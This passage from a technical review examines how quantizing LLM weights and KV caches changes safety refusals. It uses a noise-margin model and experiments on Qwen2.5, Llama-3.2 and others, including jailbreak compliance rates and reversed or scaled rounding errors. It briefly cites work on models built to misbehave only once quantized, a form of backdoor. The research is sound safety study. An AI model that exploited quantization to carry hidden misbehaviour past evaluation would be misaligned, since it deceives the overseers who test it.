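*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from tests of nine models at three precisions and six temperatures. With 4-bit AWQ, the method behind the largest change in Kadadekar's audit, seven of the nine models complied with harmful requests no more often than before quantization. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe of the nine, whose compliance rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

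Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantization and high temperature worsen each other's effects, and found that they mostly did not. Their index, which is positive when the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. Temperature increased inconsistency between samples more than quantization reduced refusals.

Operators also quantize the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model can reuse them at each step. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* and found no bit width that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

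### The margin model

The audits might differ because their models and prompts differ in how many refusals were already close to tipping. Let $m$ be the margin by which a model's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying. Suppose that rounding adds a normally distributed error to this margin, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The refusal becomes compliance if the error is below $-m$, which has probability

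$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A refusal with $m=\sigma$ flips about 16% of the time, and one with $m=3\sigma$ about 0.1% of the time.

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) uses this formula to describe quantized models and argues that $\sigma$ doubles with every bit removed. The table applies this to three refusals whose margins are 0.1, 1 and 3 times the noise at 4 bits.

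| Margin relative to 4-bit noise | Flips at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| 1 | almost never | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 3 | almost never | 0.1% | 6.7% | 23% |

The noise also turns narrow compliance into refusal. If close calls are equally common on both sides, the gains and losses cancel, and the refusal rate stays the same even though many individual replies change. To get the net effect, let $\rho(m)$ be the density of margins across prompts, with negative margins for prompts where the model complies. For small errors, the share of prompts with which it complies changes by about

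$$\Delta\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\rho'(0)$$

where $\rho'(0)$ is the slope of the density at zero. Ferrara derives the same dependence on $\sigma^2$. Doubling the error should therefore quadruple the net change, and reversing the sign of every error should make no difference on average, because $\sigma^2$ stays the same.

### Do the closest choices change first?

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from a 2026 workshop paper by Razan and Shivam, which Kaya summarizes. They measured first-token margins and compared real 4-bit rounding with random noise in the weights. The refusals that failed had the smallest margins at full precision. The noise model correctly predicted which refusals were at risk, but it predicted fewer flips than the real rounding caused.

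Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the formula on reward models. These models give each reply a numerical score, so the margin is the difference between two replies' scores. Between 89% and 100% of the decisions that changed had a margin below $2\sigma$. The formula predicted too many changes in all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, typically by 20% to 45%.

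Changes for the worse and for the better sometimes almost cancelled out. In one reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B, 4-bit rounding changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, and accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%.

Smaller models had more decisions at risk. In the Qwen3 family, the share with a margin below $2\sigma$ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. This may help explain why Kadadekar found the largest losses in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, though those models could also have had weaker safety training.

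The formula was less accurate for chat models that judged pairs of replies by choosing the token "A" or "B", which is the closest case here to a model choosing the first token of a refusal. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, and 37.6% did. Some of the changed decisions had margins of three to five times $\sigma$, where normally distributed noise would almost never cause a change.

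Ferrara applied the account to safety behavior in Qwen3.6-27B. The model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests at every level of quantization, down to 1.1 bits per weight. But an independent judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of its answers to open-ended questions. Ferrara suggests that training gives refusals wide margins but leaves only narrow margins against stereotyping.

This explanation is plausible but has little support so far, because the experiments did not measure either margin. The independent judge also found no clear rise in stereotypes with compression, with rates of 23.8% at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit. But on a second bias test, the rate rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits. The 1-bit version is a separately built low-bit model, so its refusals are weak evidence about how rounding affects the original.

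Quantization may instead move margins systematically. In a 2026 study of sixteen models, Kaya, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama found that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and that the amount of shrinkage depends on the kind of decision. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear. If every margin shrank by the same proportion, greedy decoding would make the same choices, since positive margins would stay positive. However, any noise that accompanied the shrinkage could change refusals more easily.

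*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) seems to contradict this. Across 372 compressed or otherwise altered copies, margins between two closely matched tokens fell 50.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as they rose. But proportional shrinkage would be hard to see in close matches, because a 10% reduction takes only 0.01 from a margin of 0.1, compared with 0.35 from a margin of 3.5. The two results could therefore both be right.

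### How much changes at eight bits

Almost any disturbance can change an individual reply, so Kaya first measured how much replies change under quantization that should do no harm. The study used three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with greedy decoding in the main tests. Running the same weights twice always gave identical text. Kaya then compared each original model with its 8-bit copy on 562 harmful requests, forcing every reply to begin with the same eight tokens of a compliant answer.

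The 8-bit copies exactly matched the original model's reply on only 8% of requests for Qwen2.5, 35% for Llama and 7% for Qwen3. A judge model rated one reply harmful and the other harmless on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests, respectively. The overall rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all small enough to be due to chance.

At 4 bits, the judge's verdict changed for 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of requests, about twice as many as at 8 bits. If each reply depended on a single choice, the margin model would predict around sixteen times as many changes at 4 bits as at 8. The increase is probably smaller because a reply in this test contains up to 128 choices, and a different outcome at one near-tie can change the rest of the text. Even a very small error will change the outcome of some near-ties.

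An 8-bit copy changes less in a system where each output is one decision. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested two such models and found that 8-bit copies changed about 1% to 2% more decisions than restarting the same software did. The 4-bit copies changed at least 5 percentage points more decisions than any cause other than quantization, such as switching software.

A changed reply to one harmful request is therefore very weak evidence that quantization has damaged the model's ability to refuse. Comparing refusal rates over many prompts, with an 8-bit copy of the model as a reference, gives better evidence.

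### Two models that moved in opposite directions

In Kaya's test, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content after a compliant opening for 18.0% of requests before 4-bit rounding and 24.2% after, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The other two models, Llama and Qwen3, showed no significant change.

Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which version had written which reply. By these labels, the increase for Qwen2.5 was 19.4 points. The two estimates differ partly because the replies stopped after 128 tokens. Many began with something like a refusal, started to comply and then broke off, and the judge model usually counted such replies as harmless.

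The larger figure is also much less certain, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labeled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge found neither reply harmful, so each labeled pair represents about 16 requests. If Kaya had given the two replies different labels in one more of those 25 pairs, the estimate would have moved by 2.8 points. The 4-bit copy was worse by both the judge's labels and Kaya's.

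In the second test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak without a forced opening. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them before quantization and 34.8% after, a drop of 10.3 points (interval 6.2 to 14.0). Its 8-bit copy showed no clear change. Compliance changed by −2.3 points for Qwen2.5 and +3.8 points for Qwen3, but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests.

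The 4-bit Llama also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% before quantization, so it was not better at recognizing harm. It refused about as many plain harmless requests as before. Rounding seems to have made it more likely to refuse jailbreak-style prompts in particular.

These results support only part of the idea that quantization removes weak refusals first. Rounding changes close decisions, but it can change them toward refusing as well as toward complying. Qwen2.5 fits the idea well. With no forced opening, its 4-bit copy complied with 2.7 percentage points more of the 562 requests than the original did, and with two forced tokens, which weaken the refusal, the difference was 6.8 points. Llama's refusals were also weak after a compliant opening, when the original model produced harmful content for 30.6% of requests. Rounding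 changed the verdict on nearly a fifth of the requests there, but equal numbers changed in each direction.

General damage to the models does not explain the shifts either. Kaya measured how much less probability each 4-bit copy gave to the original's harmless replies. Llama lost the least, 0.038 nats per token, but its refusals shifted the most. Qwen2.5 lost 0.144 nats per token in the default 4-bit format and 0.265 in another, MXFP4, yet its harmful replies did not increase in MXFP4.

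### Shuffling, reversing and scaling the error

Kaya altered the original weights in other ways to test whether the size of the rounding error was enough to cause these shifts. If $W$ is a matrix of weights and $Q(W)$ is its rounded version, the rounding error is $E=Q(W)-W$. The 4-bit model has weights $W+E$, and a model with weights $W-E$ has errors of the same size in the opposite direction.

Other versions shuffled the errors among the weights in each small group, or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. The table shows the change in the percentage of harmful replies from Qwen2.5 after a compliant opening, and in the percentage of successful jailbreaks against Llama.

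| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| $W+E$ in 16-bit form | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the error, $W+\tfrac12E$ | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error, $W+2E$ | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error, $W-E$ | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

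$W+E$ and $W-E$ had opposite effects in both models, but they should have had similar effects if rounding acted as independent noise on each prompt. Doubling the error made the change about 1.7 times as large in both models, and halving it left 44% of the change for Qwen2.5 and 56% for Llama. With independent noise, doubling the error should have made the change four times as large, and halving it should have left a quarter.

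A shift that many prompts share would change compliance roughly in proportion to its size. If the error moves every margin by an amount $\mu$ toward refusing, compliance falls by about $\mu\,\rho(0)$, and if it moves them toward complying, compliance rises by about as much. Even a shift smaller than the noise can cause a net loss of refusals. For example, if 100 refusals and 100 compliant replies all have a margin of $\sigma$, noise alone flips 16 of each. If the error also moves every margin by $\sigma/2$ toward complying, 31 refusals flip but only 7 compliant replies do, for a net loss of 24 refusals.

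Half the difference between the effects of $E$ and $-E$ is the part that reverses when the error's sign is flipped, and half their sum is the part that stays the same. The reversing part is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5 and −7.0 for Llama, and the constant part is +1.6 and −3.3 points, respectively. Most of each shift therefore depends on the direction of the error, although up to a third of Llama's may not.

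The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error. However, there were only six versions, and Llama's results had a standard deviation of 5.0 points, when chance differences between prompts would account for only about 2. A random error can evidently also push many of Llama's replies in the same direction, and the real rounding error may just be an unusually strong case. Taken alone, the reversed error's effect was also not clearly different from zero in either model.

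Each 4-bit copy of a model has a fixed error that affects similar prompts in similar ways, so noise is a poor description of a single copy, though it could still be a fair description of the variation across many possible copies. These fixed errors would also explain much of the disagreement between audits, because two methods that round the same weights to four bits produce different errors. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5 (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama (+1.0). Q4_K_M reproduced neither, which agrees with the small changes Kadadekar found for that format.

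Research on deliberate attacks gives stronger evidence that the pattern of the error matters. Kaya cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behaved well at full precision but misbehaved once quantized.

It is less clear what the error changes inside the model. Kaya measured each version's internal state along the refusal direction just before it began or continued its reply. As expected, the 4-bit Qwen2.5's state had shifted away from refusing, and the 4-bit Llama's had shifted slightly toward it. But MXFP4 and one of the random versions shifted Qwen2.5's state nearly as far without making the model more harmful, so this measurement cannot replace testing the replies.

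A check of general quality can also miss changes in refusals. With half the rounding error, Llama's loss on ordinary replies rose by only 0.005 nats per token, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points. A similarly small error in another model could just as well remove refusals.

### What rounding does to unlikely tokens

Most of these experiments concern choices between two strong candidates, so they say little about refusals in the tail. Almeida Felicio gives a bound that shows why. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in all token probabilities:

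$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_v|p_v-q_v|$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions before and after compression. The top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the two leading probabilities. Reversing a choice between 0.51 and 0.49 takes a total variation of just 0.01, and reversing one between 0.97 and 0.03 takes 0.47. Over 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the top token changed was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation.

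Nearly all of the measured change was among likely tokens. Almeida Felicio calculated total variation over the original model's top 64 tokens, with all the others combined into one category. Using the full vocabulary typically raised the result by only 0.1%. Rounding could still change the tail considerably in relative terms, because a token whose probability rises from one in ten million to one in a million becomes ten times as likely but adds almost nothing to the total.

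Rounding usually changes the frequency of a rare refusal without eliminating it. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 3% of the time and complies otherwise. If rounding lowers the refusing token's score by 0.5 relative to the complying token's, refusals fall to 1.8%, and if it raises the score by 0.5, they rise to 4.9%. Greedy decoding or top-p at 0.95 would remove the refusal at all three rates.

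If quantization shrank every score gap by the same factor, rare replies would become more common, just as they do when the temperature is raised. If the model refuses with probability 0.97 and rounding shrinks the gap between refusing and complying by 20%, the chance of compliance rises from 3% to about 6%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would have removed the compliant opening before rounding, but now keeps it. A quantized model could therefore lose some of the protection that sampling settings gave the original, even if all its greedy replies stayed the same.

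Kaya's main tests could not detect such changes because they used greedy decoding. In a smaller experiment, Kaya sampled three replies to each of the 562 requests from the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of two models. Based on the measured variances, two replies to the same request should receive different verdicts about 15% of the time for the 16-bit Qwen2.5 and about 21% for the 4-bit version. For Llama the figures are 18% and 20%, a difference that could be due to chance.

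That experiment gives some evidence about fairly common replies but none about rare ones, because it sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8, which would cut off an opening with a 3% chance. A proper test would sample without truncation from both versions, on prompts that the original refuses only occasionally. Distinguishing a 3% refusal rate from a 2% one would take about 3,800 independent samples from each version.
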